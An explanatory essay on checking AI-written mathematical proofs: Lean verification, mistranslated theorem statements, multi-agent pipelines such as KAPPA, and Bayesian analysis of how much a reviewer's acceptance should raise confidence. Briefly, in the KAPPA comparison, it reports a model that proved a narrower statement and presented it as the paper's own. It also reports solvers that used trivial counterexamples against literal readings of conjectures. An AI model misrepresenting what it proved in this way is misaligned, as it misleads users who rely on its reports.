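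Eight of the 13 successes already had solutions in the literature. Feng and colleagues classed the other five as apparently new; they had counted nine before searching the literature further and consulting outside experts. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) puts the number of open problems solved at four. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs, because the 13 include literature searches and some of the 700 were not really open.

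The internal reviewer was still useful because it reduced 700 problems to 212 for people to check, and the researchers write that they could not have evaluated all 700 by hand. They used its acceptance to choose which proofs to read, which is much safer than assuming the accepted proofs were correct. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes a similar approach. When a proof passes the reviewer in its revision loop, the system labels it only a "candidate", and a second agent then tries to translate it into Lean.

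## What does a formal proof checker settle, and what does it leave to a reader?

A revision loop stops when a model accepts the proof, so it can stop at a wrong one. A formal proof checker such as Lean can make that decision instead. Lean accepts a proof only if every inference obeys the rules of a formal logic, so more convincing wording doesn't help. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* (Naskręcki, 2026) describes this guarantee as absolute relative to a tiny kernel, the program that checks the inferences. The paper also warns that Lean can still accept a proof of the wrong theorem.

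### How Lean checks a proof

This is a short Lean proof that $2ab \le a^2 + b^2$ for all real numbers $a$ and $b$:

```
theorem two_ab (a b : ℝ) : 2 * a * b ≤ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 := by
  have h : 0 ≤ (a - b) ^ 2 := sq_nonneg (a - b)
  nlinarith [h]
```

The first line states the theorem. The second uses a result from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, to show that a square is never negative. The third calls a tactic, a program that searches for the remaining algebraic steps.

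Lean builds a much longer object from these lines, spelling out every inference, and passes it to the kernel. The kernel tests each inference against a fixed set of rules, so if a bug in a tactic produces a bad inference, the kernel rejects it. A user therefore has to trust the kernel, but not the tactics or whoever wrote the three lines. It makes no difference whether the writer was a person or a model, or whether the session that wrote the proof still exists. The kernel could also have a bug, so programmers have written separate checkers that can test the same object.

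Lean would also reject the disguised version of Cauchy's false proof, in which the solver claims to fix $n$ before choosing $h$. The choice of $n$ depends on $r_n(x+h)$, and a Lean proof can't use $h$ before introducing it. If the solver introduces $h$ first, Lean requires a proof that this $h$ is small enough for the chosen $s_n$. The solver has no such proof, so the last step fails regardless of wording. Sun's step expansion requires similar detail, but a model still judges the result.

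### What the kernel takes as given

The simplest check is for unfinished steps. A writer can use the placeholder "sorry" instead of any proof, and Lean gives a warning but treats the step as proved. A writer can also declare any statement an axiom, which the kernel then accepts without proof. A false axiom makes every statement provable. Both problems are easy to detect because Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, including any hidden "sorry". A finished proof normally needs only Lean's three standard axioms.

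Checking the hypotheses takes more judgment. A research paper usually cites results that nobody has formalised, and a translator has to decide how to include them. KAPPA (She and Wang, 2026) is a set of AI agents that translate a paper's proofs into Lean. She and Wang note that two similar systems add cited results as axioms, whereas KAPPA makes each one a named hypothesis. The Lean theorem then reads "if this cited result holds, then …", so a reader can see what it assumes.

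But a theorem is true and useless if nothing can satisfy its hypothesis. In one of She and Wang's tests, the agents proved a theorem about every "Brownian bridge", a type of random process they defined by listing its properties. If no process had all those properties, the theorem would apply to nothing. The kernel can't detect this, so KAPPA's report lists the existence of such a process as something for a person to confirm.

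Errors in definitions can be even harder to notice. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example that amounts to the following argument. Let $n$ be the least natural number for which $x_1 + x_2 = n$ has no solution in natural numbers, and let $r = 1/(n+1)$. Then $(r+1)^2 = r^2 + 2r + 1$. There is no such $n$, because $x_1 = n$, $x_2 = 0$ is always a solution, so $r$ is undefined. But Mathlib's function for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so in the Lean version $n$ is 0, $r$ is 1, and Lean accepts the proof.

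Software can at least ensure that the statement doesn't change while a model works on the proof. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the Lean comparator, a tool that checks that a finished proof establishes the statement exactly as written. The tool doesn't check whether the statement matches the paper it came from.

### Gaps that several AI reviews missed

The clearest comparison between informal review and formalisation comes from *An Equidistribution Conjecture for Quotient-Closed and Submodule-Closed Subcategories* (Enomoto, 2026). It concerns algebras whose modules are all built from a finite list of basic ones. The conjecture is that, for each size, the number of collections of basic modules closed under taking quotients equals the number closed under taking submodules. The paper proves this for the five smallest and five largest sizes, and for every size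 in several families of algebras.

AI models contributed to most of the proofs. Claude Fable 5 proposed the conjecture and wrote the first proof for size three, while GPT-5.6 Sol proved the result for size four. Both models and Claude Opus 5 repeatedly reviewed the manuscript, and Enomoto read it line by line.

On 31 July he asked GPT-5.6 Sol to formalise the paper in Lean. By the next day, this work had exposed gaps in the arguments for sizes three and four that several independent AI reviews had missed. GPT-5.6 Sol repaired both the arguments and their Lean versions, and spent eight days formalising almost the entire paper.

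GPT-5.6 Sol had produced the size-four result and missed the gap in it. The same model could find and repair the gap once it had to write every step in a form that Lean would accept. In the olympiad marking experiment by Ospanov and colleagues, a change of task also helped a model find errors it had missed.

This is one project, though, and Enomoto doesn't report how many errors the reviews caught, which models wrote the reviews that missed these gaps, or whether those models worked in fresh sessions. So we can't get an error rate from it. He concludes that the models' "informal agreement is not a certificate of correctness", which seems right.

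A check of the Lean version against the manuscript on 9 August found that two parts of the main theorem relied on extra hypotheses, which the paper didn't assume and nobody had derived from its assumptions. The kernel didn't flag this because the theorem with the extra hypotheses was correctly proved. After more work, the Lean version no longer needed them, and GPT-5.6 Sol's formalisation compiled in full on 10 August.

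### How often do translations go wrong?

Even experts often mistranslate theorems. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months writing Lean statements of the main results of 50 papers from one of the top journals, leaving the proofs blank. After reviewing every statement by hand, they had Claude Fable 5 audit each file, then GPT-5.6 Sol, then Claude Fable 5 again.

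The audits found no significant problem with 32 of the 50 papers. For 11, they found mistakes in the Lean version, so 22% of the Lean statements were wrong after experts had written and reviewed them. For the other seven, the paper itself left out an assumption the theorem needs.

Nearly all the missing assumptions were trivial. For example, one theorem bounds a probability strictly between 0 and 1 above by a multiple of $\log \ell$. This fails when $\ell = 1$, because the logarithm is 0 and the probability is positive. Any specialist would assume $\ell \ge 2$, but the literal Lean translation doesn't include that assumption, so it is false and nobody could prove it.

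The rate for research mathematics in general may be higher than 22%. Of the 50 papers, 36 were in the easiest of five categories, where Mathlib already contains every definition the statement needs. None came from the two hardest categories, which include 74 of the 207 papers that Browning and colleagues considered. A translator who has to build new definitions has more chances to make a mistake. The audits may also have missed some errors, although nobody had found any more since the dataset's release.

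A proof can partly test the statement. By 2 October 2026, people using AI systems had submitted accepted Lean proofs for 40 of the 50 statements. These 40 statements can't contain a mistake that makes them false, but they could still be weaker than the theorems in the papers, since a weaker statement is easier to prove. The audit prompt uses this idea when it encourages the model to try special cases and look for a simple proof or disproof, because a very short proof of a major theorem suggests that the Lean statement is wrong.

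Browning and colleagues also report figures for FormalConjectures, a collection of mainly open problems written in Lean. By the same date it held 3,604 statements, and its maintainers had merged 511 fixes for mistranslations. That is about 14 fixes per 100 statements, but the share of statements with errors could be higher or lower, because one statement may need several fixes and others may contain errors nobody has noticed. Mistranslations matter more for open problems, because a model that proves a mistranslated conjecture may appear to have solved a problem that is still open.

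Automatic translation can be much worse. According to Bastounis and colleagues, Meta announced in spring 2026 that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AI models checking that the translations were faithful. When Lean users examined the results, one of them looked at a book with a reported 56% of its target statements formalised and couldn't find any formalised statement without a fatal error. Lean didn't flag these errors because the files compiled.

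Reviewers can also find it hard to agree on what counts as a faithful translation. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) reports that pairs of human reviewers agreed on only 70–75% of 69 translated statements, which was not much better than chance. AI judges had apparently rejected these statements, and if they were unusually debatable, agreement on ordinary ones would be higher. Claude Opus 5.5, working with Lean and the source textbooks, agreed with the human majority on 80% of the 69. It also found at least two real errors that the majority had missed, including a dropped condition $a \le b$ without which the statement was false.

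### A smaller job for a fresh instance

Once Lean has checked a proof, a fresh instance only has to compare the theorem in the paper with the theorem in Lean, including the definitions behind it. This is usually a much shorter task than reviewing the proof, and the instance can test its objections on small cases in Lean. It needs the paper and its conventions, but not the history of the writing session.

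KAPPA builds its review around this comparison. Each agent has its own context, and no agent reviews its own work. For each theorem or lemma in a paper, the main steps are:

1. A drafter translates the statement into Lean, along with each step of the paper's proof, and leaves the proofs blank.
2. A second agent, called the gate, compares the draft with the paper. It checks the hypotheses, quantifiers, domains and constants, and rejects an unfaithful draft.
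3. A script records a fingerprint of the approved statement and its definitions, a code that changes if anyone alters them.
4. A prover fills in the proofs, following the paper's argument. If a step has no valid justification, it leaves a gap and moves on.
5. An auditor recompiles the files, compares the fingerprints, and looks for extra axioms and any remaining "sorry".

If the prover flags a possible error in the paper, another agent investigates and tries to construct a counterexample in Lean. KAPPA records the error only after a third agent confirms it.

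The order matters because a prover that can't finish a proof could otherwise make the theorem easier. One of She and Wang's test papers claims that a constant $C$ exists with $p(1-p)/n \le C/n$ for all $n$ and $p$. If a translator lets $C$ depend on $n$, the result is easier to prove but is no longer the paper's claim. Cauchy's proof involves the same kind of quantifier change, but here a reviewer only has to find it in one line. The drafter translated this claim correctly. On a different paper, the gate rejected a draft because it contradicted a definition and relied on a false hypothesis that would have made the theorem vacuously true.

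The gate is a Claude Opus model and the drafter is a Claude Sonnet model. Because they come from the same family, they may share some misunderstandings, and the gate would miss a definition that both misread in the same way. KAPPA's report prints the main statements beside their places in the paper so that the authors can compare them.

She and Wang tested KAPPA on three published statistics papers whose authors had later corrected them. The agents saw only the uncorrected versions and had no network access. KAPPA found the known error in all three papers, at the step identified in the correction. It also found nine problems that aren't in the corrections, including two theorems that are false as printed. The researchers confirmed all nine by hand and found no false alarms. Each paper took two to three hours and cost $36 to $65 to check.

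In the most convincing case, a paper had called a corollary "a direct consequence" of a theorem about a sampling method. KAPPA proved in Lean that one of the theorem's conditions fails exactly when a parameter $\beta$ is between 2 and $\log_2 6$ (about 2.585), a range the corollary covers. The paper's published correction gives the same range. It appeared in September 2026, after the models' training data ended in June, so they can't have been trained on it. But the researchers chose which part of the paper to check with the correction in mind, which made the test easier.

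They also gave the three papers directly to Claude Opus 5.5, once with Lean and once as plain text in a chat. The papers contain 23 results in all:

| | KAPPA | Claude with Lean | Claude, text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results classified correctly | 23 | 20 | 21 |
| Verdicts with unconditional Lean evidence for the paper's own statement | 15 | 12 | 0 |
| Verdicts with a hidden assumption, a narrower statement or no Lean evidence | 0 | 6 | 13 |

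The plain chat did nearly as well as KAPPA at classifying results, and the grading may favour KAPPA a little because it relied partly on hand checks of problems KAPPA had found. The two differ more in what a reader can confirm afterwards. Claude with Lean sometimes proved a narrower statement and presented it as the paper's. A reader who heard that Lean had accepted the proof could easily miss this mistake.

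Other projects use similar separations. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* describes a system in which two reviewers must approve a statement before any agent starts the proof. It also describes Palomar, a registry of Lean proofs that adds an AI review of each statement, with a notice to users that this isn't expert review. In Tau Ceti, an AI-built Lean library, new definitions start out untrusted and gain trust as they survive hostile review and as more results are built on them. Building on a definition helps test it because a wrong definition often makes some expected theorem unprovable.

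A fresh instance can notice that two statements differ without being able to tell which one the author intended. If a repair would substantially change a main result, *PaperFormalizer* (2026), a system for translating research papers, waits for the author to decide. *A Lean Formalization of the Hamilton–Perelman Proof of Thurston's Geometrization Conjecture* (2026) describes a project with a separate AI builder and reviewer, in which the human authors also remain responsible for the theorem's statement and interpretation.

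### Does a Lean proof show that the written proof is right?

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems asks whether their solutions can "blow up", meaning that a flow starts smooth but reaches infinite speed in finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions can blow up, and released it in prose and in Lean. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gives mathematicians confidence in the result.

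Lean can't determine which version of a problem matters, so a reader first has to look at which theorem OpenAI proved. Its proof applies a carefully constructed external force to the fluid. The official Clay problem explicitly allows this, so a fresh instance that compared the Clay statement with the Lean statement could correctly report a match. But most experts wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up without such a force. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett quotes a mathematician who says this main problem remains unsolved, and reports a later proof that OpenAI's method can't be extended to solve it.

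Bastounis and colleagues raise a separate objection by distinguishing two tasks that people call autoformalisation. In the first, an AI system receives a correct Lean statement and a prose proof, and succeeds if it produces any Lean proof of the statement. In the second, it must translate the argument itself, so that each lemma and step in Lean corresponds to the prose. Success at the first task shows that the theorem is true, but the prose proof may still be wrong.

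They demonstrate this with the claim that $p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative for $x \ge -1$. Their deliberately wrong proof factorises $p(x)$ as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ and says that both factors are nonnegative. At $x = 0$, this product is $-1$, while $p(0)$ is 1. The correct factorisation is $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to write the wrong argument in Lean, it used the correct factorisation, and Lean accepted the proof. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but the user's proof is still wrong.

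KAPPA avoided this on one of its test papers because it had to follow the paper's argument. The paper's last result is true, but the paper derives it from a false lemma. A system that accepts any Lean proof could have proved the result another way. KAPPA reported that the conclusion might well be true but that the paper's proof doesn't establish it.

OpenAI describes its Lean files as formalisations of the results in its paper. Bastounis and colleagues found two places where they differ. The simpler one is in Lemma 8.6, which inverts an operator $N$ on functions of two periodic variables. Write $\|F\|_{C^r}$ for the largest size reached by $F$ or any of its derivatives up to order $r$. The two versions are

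$$\text{paper: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m\,\|F\|_{C^{m+4}}, \qquad \text{Lean: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le K_m\,\|F\|_{C^{m+5}}.$$

The paper's estimate controls $m$ derivatives of the output using bounds on $m+4$ derivatives of the input, while the Lean version requires bounds on $m+5$. The Lean lemma is weaker because it assumes more, so Lean hasn't checked the estimate printed in the paper.

The printed estimate nevertheless looks right. If $m+4$ derivatives of $F$ are bounded, its Fourier coefficient at frequency $k$ shrinks at least as fast as $|k|^{-(m+4)}$. Inverting $N$ weakens this decay by one power of $|k|$, and taking $m$ derivatives weakens it by $m$ more, which leaves $|k|^{-3}$. The sum of such terms over a two-dimensional grid of frequencies is finite because 3 is greater than 2. The Lean proof uses a sum with exponent 4, so it needs one more derivative. Lean accepted the final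 theorem, so the weaker estimate was enough to prove it.

The second difference, which is harder to dismiss by a quick calculation, is that the paper and the Lean files give different bounds for a term involving pressure and prove them by different methods. The paper's proof uses a cited theorem about certain integral operators. The Lean proof avoids this theorem, so it wouldn't reveal a mistake in how the paper applied it.

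Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Reed (2026), reporting on the dispute for El-Balad.com, quotes Hansen as adding that they don't call it correct either. The report's headline refers to a proof error, but the report gives no evidence of an error in the theorem. As of 8 October, it described no reply from OpenAI, and it was not yet known whether the company would revise the Lean files or defend them.

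Their main point is sound, but they overstate it when they write that a correct formal proof gives no information about the prose proof. Lean's check shows that the theorem is true, so the prose proof can't be wrong because its conclusion is false. Where a Lean lemma matches a printed one, the reader also knows that the printed lemma is true. Two mismatches in a long paper show that a reader can't assume the rest matches, but they don't show how much of it fails to match.

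They also argue that no AI system can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because deciding whether a text's definitions make sense can be harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. Their proof uses definitions like the "least $n$" above, but with equations for which no general method can tell whether such an $n$ exists. This limit applies to the worst cases and doesn't show that ordinary lemmas are hard to translate. A translator who can't tell whether $n$ exists can also add its existence as a hypothesis, as KAPPA does with unproved inputs.

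Fresh instances can help with this comparison too. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra whether Lemma 8.6 had a faithful translation, it found the extra derivative in under four minutes. They had told it which lemma to examine and that they were concerned about it, so we don't know whether it would have found the mismatch without those hints. But they could check its answer by comparing two formulas.

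How much a reader needs to check depends on what they want from the proof. Anthropic's recent formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, which nobody will read, but the theorem's statement takes one line and uses only whole numbers. A reader who wants to know that the theorem is true can check that line, the definitions behind it and the list of axioms. A reader who wants to use the four-derivative estimate from OpenAI's paper can't rely on Lean for it and has to check the written proof of Lemma 8.6.

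## How much should an acceptance raise confidence in a theorem?

Many AI-written proofs have no Lean version. Only about 45% of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code, and three of the others have since been retracted because of a sign error, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A reader of a paper without Lean code can ask a fresh instance to review the proof. The verdict will sometimes be wrong, so it can only raise or lower the reader's confidence in the proof, and probability theory gives a rule for how much.

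### Bayes' rule for a verdict

Let $C$ be the event that the proof is correct, $W$ the event that it is wrong, and $A$ the event that the reviewer accepts it. By the definition of conditional probability,

$$P(C\mid A) = \frac{P(A\mid C)\,P(C)}{P(A)}, \qquad P(W\mid A) = \frac{P(A\mid W)\,P(W)}{P(A)}.$$

Dividing the first equation by the second cancels $P(A)$:

$$\frac{P(C\mid A)}{P(W\mid A)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(W)} \times \frac{P(A\mid C)}{P(A\mid W)}.$$

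After an acceptance, the odds that the proof is correct equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the rate of accepting correct proofs divided by the rate of accepting wrong ones.

For example, the strict olympiad grader that Dang and colleagues built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an old model, accepted 73.9% of correct solutions and 17.2% of wrong ones. An acceptance therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 4.3. If a proof has a 10% chance of being correct, an acceptance raises its odds from 1 to 9 to 4.3 to 9, or about 32%. A proof that starts at 50% rises to about 81%.

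A second acceptance multiplies the odds by 4.3 again only if the two reviews err independently, which would raise a proof that started at 10% to 67%. If the reviews' verdicts have a correlation of 0.5 on both correct and wrong proofs, the correlation formula for two reviewers implies that 64% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones pass both. The combined likelihood ratio is 6.4 instead of 18.5, and the same proof reaches only 41%. The second review adds little because it passes 59% of the wrong proofs that the first one accepted.

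| Chance before review | One acceptance | Two, independent | Two, correlation 0.5 | One rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 16% | 6% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 32% | 67% | 41% | 3% |
| 50% | 81% | 95% | 86% | 24% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% | 98% | 74% |

The probability that a proof was correct before review matters as much as the reviewer's reliability. An accepted proof of a routine lemma is probably correct, but a claimed proof of a famous open problem may still be very unlikely to be correct, even after two reviewers accept it.

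These figures are for one grader on olympiad problems. The error rates that Kong and colleagues measured on harder university-level proofs give different ratios:

| Reviewer | Acceptance multiplies the odds by | Rejection divides the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Dang and colleagues' strict grader (olympiad) | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.8 | 8.2 |
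| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.6 | 10.5 |

An acceptance from a lenient reviewer such as Claude Opus 4.8 should raise confidence only a little, but a rejection is strong evidence of a mistake. Longer reasoning didn't make GPT-5.5's acceptances more informative, since the ratio was also 3.0 on its next lower setting.

Leniency also affects what a user should conclude when two fresh instances disagree. If a reviewer accepts a share $t$ of correct proofs and a share $f$ of wrong ones, one acceptance and one rejection multiply the odds by

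$$\frac{t(1-t)}{f(1-f)}.$$

The correlation cancels if it is the same for correct and wrong proofs. For the strict grader this ratio is 1.35, so a split verdict slightly favours the proof. For Claude Opus 4.8 it is about 0.15, so a split verdict counts heavily against the proof. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic checkers, similarly reports that when checkers disagreed about a solution to a mathematics problem, the solution was usually incorrect, which suggests that the checkers were lenient.

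A proof's length changes the ratio too. A correct proof passes only if the reviewer raises no false alarm at any step, and *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that the chances of clearing each step multiply. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step, a correct 60-step proof passes 94% of the time. At 0.5% per step, it passes 74% of the time, close to the strict grader's overall rate.

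### Twenty-four acceptances of a wrong proof

A correlation of 0.5 may be too optimistic for the errors that matter most. Moshkov and colleagues audited the panel of Nemotron reviewers behind their olympiad system. The panel had accepted 25 proofs from a development set, and two were wrong. Each wrong proof had received full marks in all 24 of its reviews, eight from each of three versions of the model. If the reviews were independent and each had an even chance of missing the error, a given wrong proof would pass all 24 about once in 17 million times.

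Sun similarly found that reviewers given ordinary prompts repeatedly accepted the same invalid proofs, and concluded that random variation wasn't the cause. Multiplying the odds by 4.3 for each of 24 acceptances would therefore be badly wrong.

The audit does support requiring unanimity. When the researchers relaxed the rule from 16 acceptances out of 16 to 14, the false acceptance rate rose from about 1% to 17%. Requiring unanimity helped catch errors that only one or two reviews noticed.

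### What an 84% acceptance rate can hide

Jenne and colleagues drew their 200 conjectures from a collection they call OpenConjecture. GPT-5.6 Sol tried each conjecture first, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro tried those left unresolved, and GPT-6 Astra Pro tried those that still remained. New instances of the solving model accepted between 80% and 85% of the proofs and counterexamples from the first two passes, and all 17 from the third.

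To estimate how many of the attempts were correct, let $s$ be the share accepted and $c$ the share that is correct. With $t$ and $f$ as before,

$$s = ct + (1-c)f, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c = \frac{s-f}{t-f}.$$

The study reports $s$, which is 84% overall, but not $t$ or $f$. Very different reviewers could have produced the same result:

| Correct attempts accepted | Wrong attempts accepted | Share of all attempts correct | Share of accepted attempts correct |
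|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 84% | 100% |
| 95% | 50% | 76% | 85% |
| 90% | 80% | 40% | 43% |

In the last row, $t$ and $f$ are close together, so the reviewer can hardly tell correct attempts from incorrect ones. If they were equal, the acceptance rate would be 84% whether every attempt was correct or none was.

The perfect score in the third pass is just as hard to interpret. At the earlier acceptance rate of about 81%, 17 acceptances in a row would happen about 3% of the time, so something probably changed. GPT-6 Astra Pro may have written better proofs or reviewed them more leniently. Two models had already failed on these conjectures, which is a reason to start with a lower prior, though the third model was stronger and could use their notes.

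Even a correct verdict may be about a statement that differs from the intended one. Jenne and colleagues told the solvers to interpret each conjecture in the spirit its authors intended, but some still offered the trivial group, which has one element, or a standard graph on five vertices as a counterexample. In several responses, the solver wrote that the example refuted the conjecture "exactly as stated", then suggested a corrected version that it wouldn't refute. A model asked to assess one counterexample's novelty wrote that it seemed to exploit a missing hypothesis.

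A user who wants to know whether the intended conjecture is settled therefore needs a second factor:

$$P(\text{settled as intended} \mid A) = P(C\mid A) \times P(\text{intended reading} \mid C, A).$$

The second factor can be small. Of the 63 Aletheia solutions to Erdős problems that mathematicians found technically correct, only 13 (21%) addressed the intended problem. Formal checking doesn't remove this factor. On the website Left to Solve, people can point AI agents at 45,232 open problems. Number 10's *Left to Solve AI Math Claims Face Verification Concerns* (2026) reports that many of the site's machine-accepted submissions address the wrong mathematical question, though news coverage in December repeated the site's count of 2,616 solved problems.

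### When later sessions rely on accepted lemmas

Long projects often pass results from one session to the next. Dang and colleagues' procedure does this by giving new solvers its saved lemmas as proven. This reuse seems to help well beyond the hand-picked problems they first tested it on. When they removed the lemma step and allowed up to about 2.1 million tokens per problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on all 30 advanced problems fell from 55% to 34.3%.

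But calling a lemma "proven" hides how likely it is to be right. Suppose that a proof relies on 20 lemmas, each independently 98% likely to be correct. The chance that all of them are correct is

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67.$$

If 20 accepted results each have an independent 98% chance of being correct, there is about a one in three chance that at least one is wrong. For a 95% chance that all 20 are right, each would have to be about 99.7% likely to be correct.

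One accepting review may leave confidence in a lemma well below 98%. At the illustrative rates, a lemma reaches 98% after an acceptance only if it was already about 92% likely to be right. If twenty lemmas each start at 50% and pass one review, the chance that all of them are right is only about 1.5%.

Real errors aren't independent, but dependence can raise the chance that a whole proof is right as well as lower it. If each lemma is 98% likely to be right and the errors never occur together, the chance that all 20 are right falls to 60%. If the lemmas can only be wrong together, because of one shared misunderstanding, the chance is 98%. But that misunderstanding would be hard to detect. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes AI tools for economic theory, warns that a flawed lemma shared by the proposer and the verifier would pass its checks.

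A later session can reduce this risk by treating saved lemmas as claims to check. In OpenConjecture's later passes, the prompt labeled the previous attempt "untrusted research notes" and instructed the model to verify anything it used. One third-pass response reported that a central inequality in the second attempt was false. Seven of the 11 third-pass proofs still built on the earlier attempts, so an error could have carried over if the model missed it.

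### Hume's doubts about long calculations

David Hume made a similar argument about accumulated error in the eighteenth century. In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, he writes that the rules of mathematics are certain but the people who apply them make mistakes, so "all knowledge degenerates into probability". Nobody is completely certain of a very long sum, but any long sum is a series of additions of two numbers, and if each of those were certain, the total would be too. Hume concludes that even a single addition is only probable. This is the lemma calculation in reverse, since a product of probabilities can be less than 1 only if at least one of them is less than 1.

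Hume also says that a mathematician's confidence in a new proof grows each time the mathematician goes over it, grows more when friends approve, and is greatest when the whole learned world agrees. This order makes sense if errors are correlated, because a friend is less likely than the author to repeat the author's mistake. A fresh instance has the author's weights but not its history, so its chance of repeating the mistake is probably somewhere between the author's and the friend's.

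Hume then argues that anyone who estimates how often they make mistakes could be wrong about that estimate, and about their estimate of that error, and so on. He thinks each new doubt must lower the original probability until nothing is left. He says people keep their beliefs in practice because the mind can't sustain such strained reasoning.

In *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, Millican describes the standard objection, that further reflection need not lower a probability. He argues for one he considers more fundamental, that reason doesn't oblige anyone to keep repeating the doubt.

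The standard objection is right about a single acceptance, but Hume's doubt still matters when reviews are repeated. Suppose a user thinks the reviewer accepts either 7.2% or 27.2% of wrong proofs, with equal probability. The average is still 17.2%, so one acceptance raises confidence in a proof from 10% to 32%, as before. But two acceptances now raise it to 61% instead of 67%, even if the reviews are independent once the true rate is known. A wrong proof is more likely to pass both reviews if the reviewer is lenient, so the first acceptance is also evidence that the second will be less reliable. Uncertainty about the reviewer therefore has the same effect as correlation between reviews. Testing the reviewer on proofs that experts have already marked can remove that uncertainty, but repeating the review can't.

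### How human refereeing compares

Human reviewers also accept wrong proofs. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem that was accepted for 11 years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw.

Kempe removed one region from a map, coloured the rest, and then freed a colour for the missing region by swapping two colours along a chain of neighbouring regions. When the missing region has five neighbours, the proof may need two swaps. Each swap works by itself, but the first can change the chain that the second depends on. As in Cauchy's false proof, a reader who checks the steps separately can approve each one and miss that they don't work together.

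The four-colour theorem is true, however, and Appel and Haken used Kempe's chains in their successful proof. Mathematicians who accepted Kempe's proof were wrong about the proof but right about the theorem. Confidence in a theorem can therefore be higher than confidence in its proof:

$$P(\text{theorem true}\mid A) = P(C\mid A) + P(W\mid A)\,P(\text{theorem true}\mid W, A).$$

If an accepted proof is 32% likely to be correct, and half of the wrong proofs that are accepted are of true theorems, the theorem is 66% likely to be true. Most of the extra 34 percentage points come from the theorem's own plausibility rather than from the review.

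In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis use Kempe's case to argue that a proof is only one step towards confidence in a theorem. A mathematician explains the proof to colleagues, circulates a draft and sends it to referees. After publication, other mathematicians restate the theorem in their own terms, generalise it, find new proofs and use it as a lemma. If these uses don't lead to contradictions, confidence grows.

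Refereeing is therefore only one stage of the human process, and even careful experts can fail at it. In one of the paper's examples, an American group and a Japanese group announced contradictory results about a homotopy group, an object that topologists use to describe shapes. They exchanged proofs, but neither group could find a mistake in the other's, though each had every reason to look for one. A third group's new proof, which supported the American result, shifted opinion. A user might likewise learn more by asking a fresh instance to prove the statement without seeing the original proof, although two copies of the same model could still make the same mistake.

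These cases are memorable failures, so they don't give an error rate for ordinary refereeing. De Millo and colleagues cite an estimate of 200,000 theorems published a year, most of which other mathematicians ignore. Reusing a lemma adds confidence only if someone would notice a contradiction, and a session that takes saved lemmas as true may not notice one.

DeMillo and Lipton (2026), two of the 1979 authors, call OpenAI's 722 papers "industrial pollution" in *The Industrialization of Noise* and argue that so many papers will exhaust the limited attention of human readers. This is a serious worry, but fresh-session review can reduce the load. If 10 out of 100 proofs are correct, a reviewer with the illustrative rates would pass about 23, and about seven of those would be correct. People would have about 77 fewer proofs to read, but they would miss two or three correct ones.

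### Is it enough to be told that a proof is right?

De Millo and colleagues also argued that people can't come to believe a long formal verification the way they come to believe an ordinary proof, because nobody can really read it. People either accept it on faith or don't accept it at all. The recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is a good test of this view. According to *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean that no human has read through. Two organisations that support Lean and its library declared "full confidence" in it the day after its release, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026).

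People can evidently gain confidence in a proof without reading it. In *When science communicators spread misinformation*, the blogger sunshowers (2026) argues that this is the purpose of a formal system, which separates whether a theorem is valid from whether anyone understands it.

The mathematician Benjamin Friedman is uneasy about accepting results because they were checked in Lean, though he does accept them. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he calls his belief in them "basically an appeal to authority". He says he doesn't *know* that a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. He borrows an example from the writer David Bessis, in which someone tries to imagine a straight line crossing a circle at three points and soon sees why it can't. The failed attempt gives them their own reason to believe the result, which a Lean certificate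 doesn't.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede go further and make this requirement part of what a proof is. They argue that a proof should be intelligible, so that people can share it and learn from it. Like Easwaran, they stress that a proof gives reasons that don't depend on someone else's word.

One reply is that mathematicians already rely on testimony routinely. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that, in practice, mathematicians have to trust one another outside their own fields. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Stepan Nesterov (2026), a doctoral student at Stanford, writes that the picture of mathematics as absolute truth that doesn't depend on trust was always "a convenient lie". His reason is that, to his knowledge, no mathematician has ever submitted a paper in the fully formal style that the definition of proof requires.

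The reply shows that relying on someone else's verdict isn't in itself a mistake, but some verdicts deserve more trust than others. A specialist who vouches for a lemma usually has a track record and can defend it to other specialists. Lean's rules are public and people can inspect its kernel, although Xena notes that it has had a soundness bug, which can let a false statement through. A fresh instance's acceptance is much weaker evidence than either, because it may only triple or quadruple the odds, and often nobody has measured the instance's error rates on the kind of proof in question.

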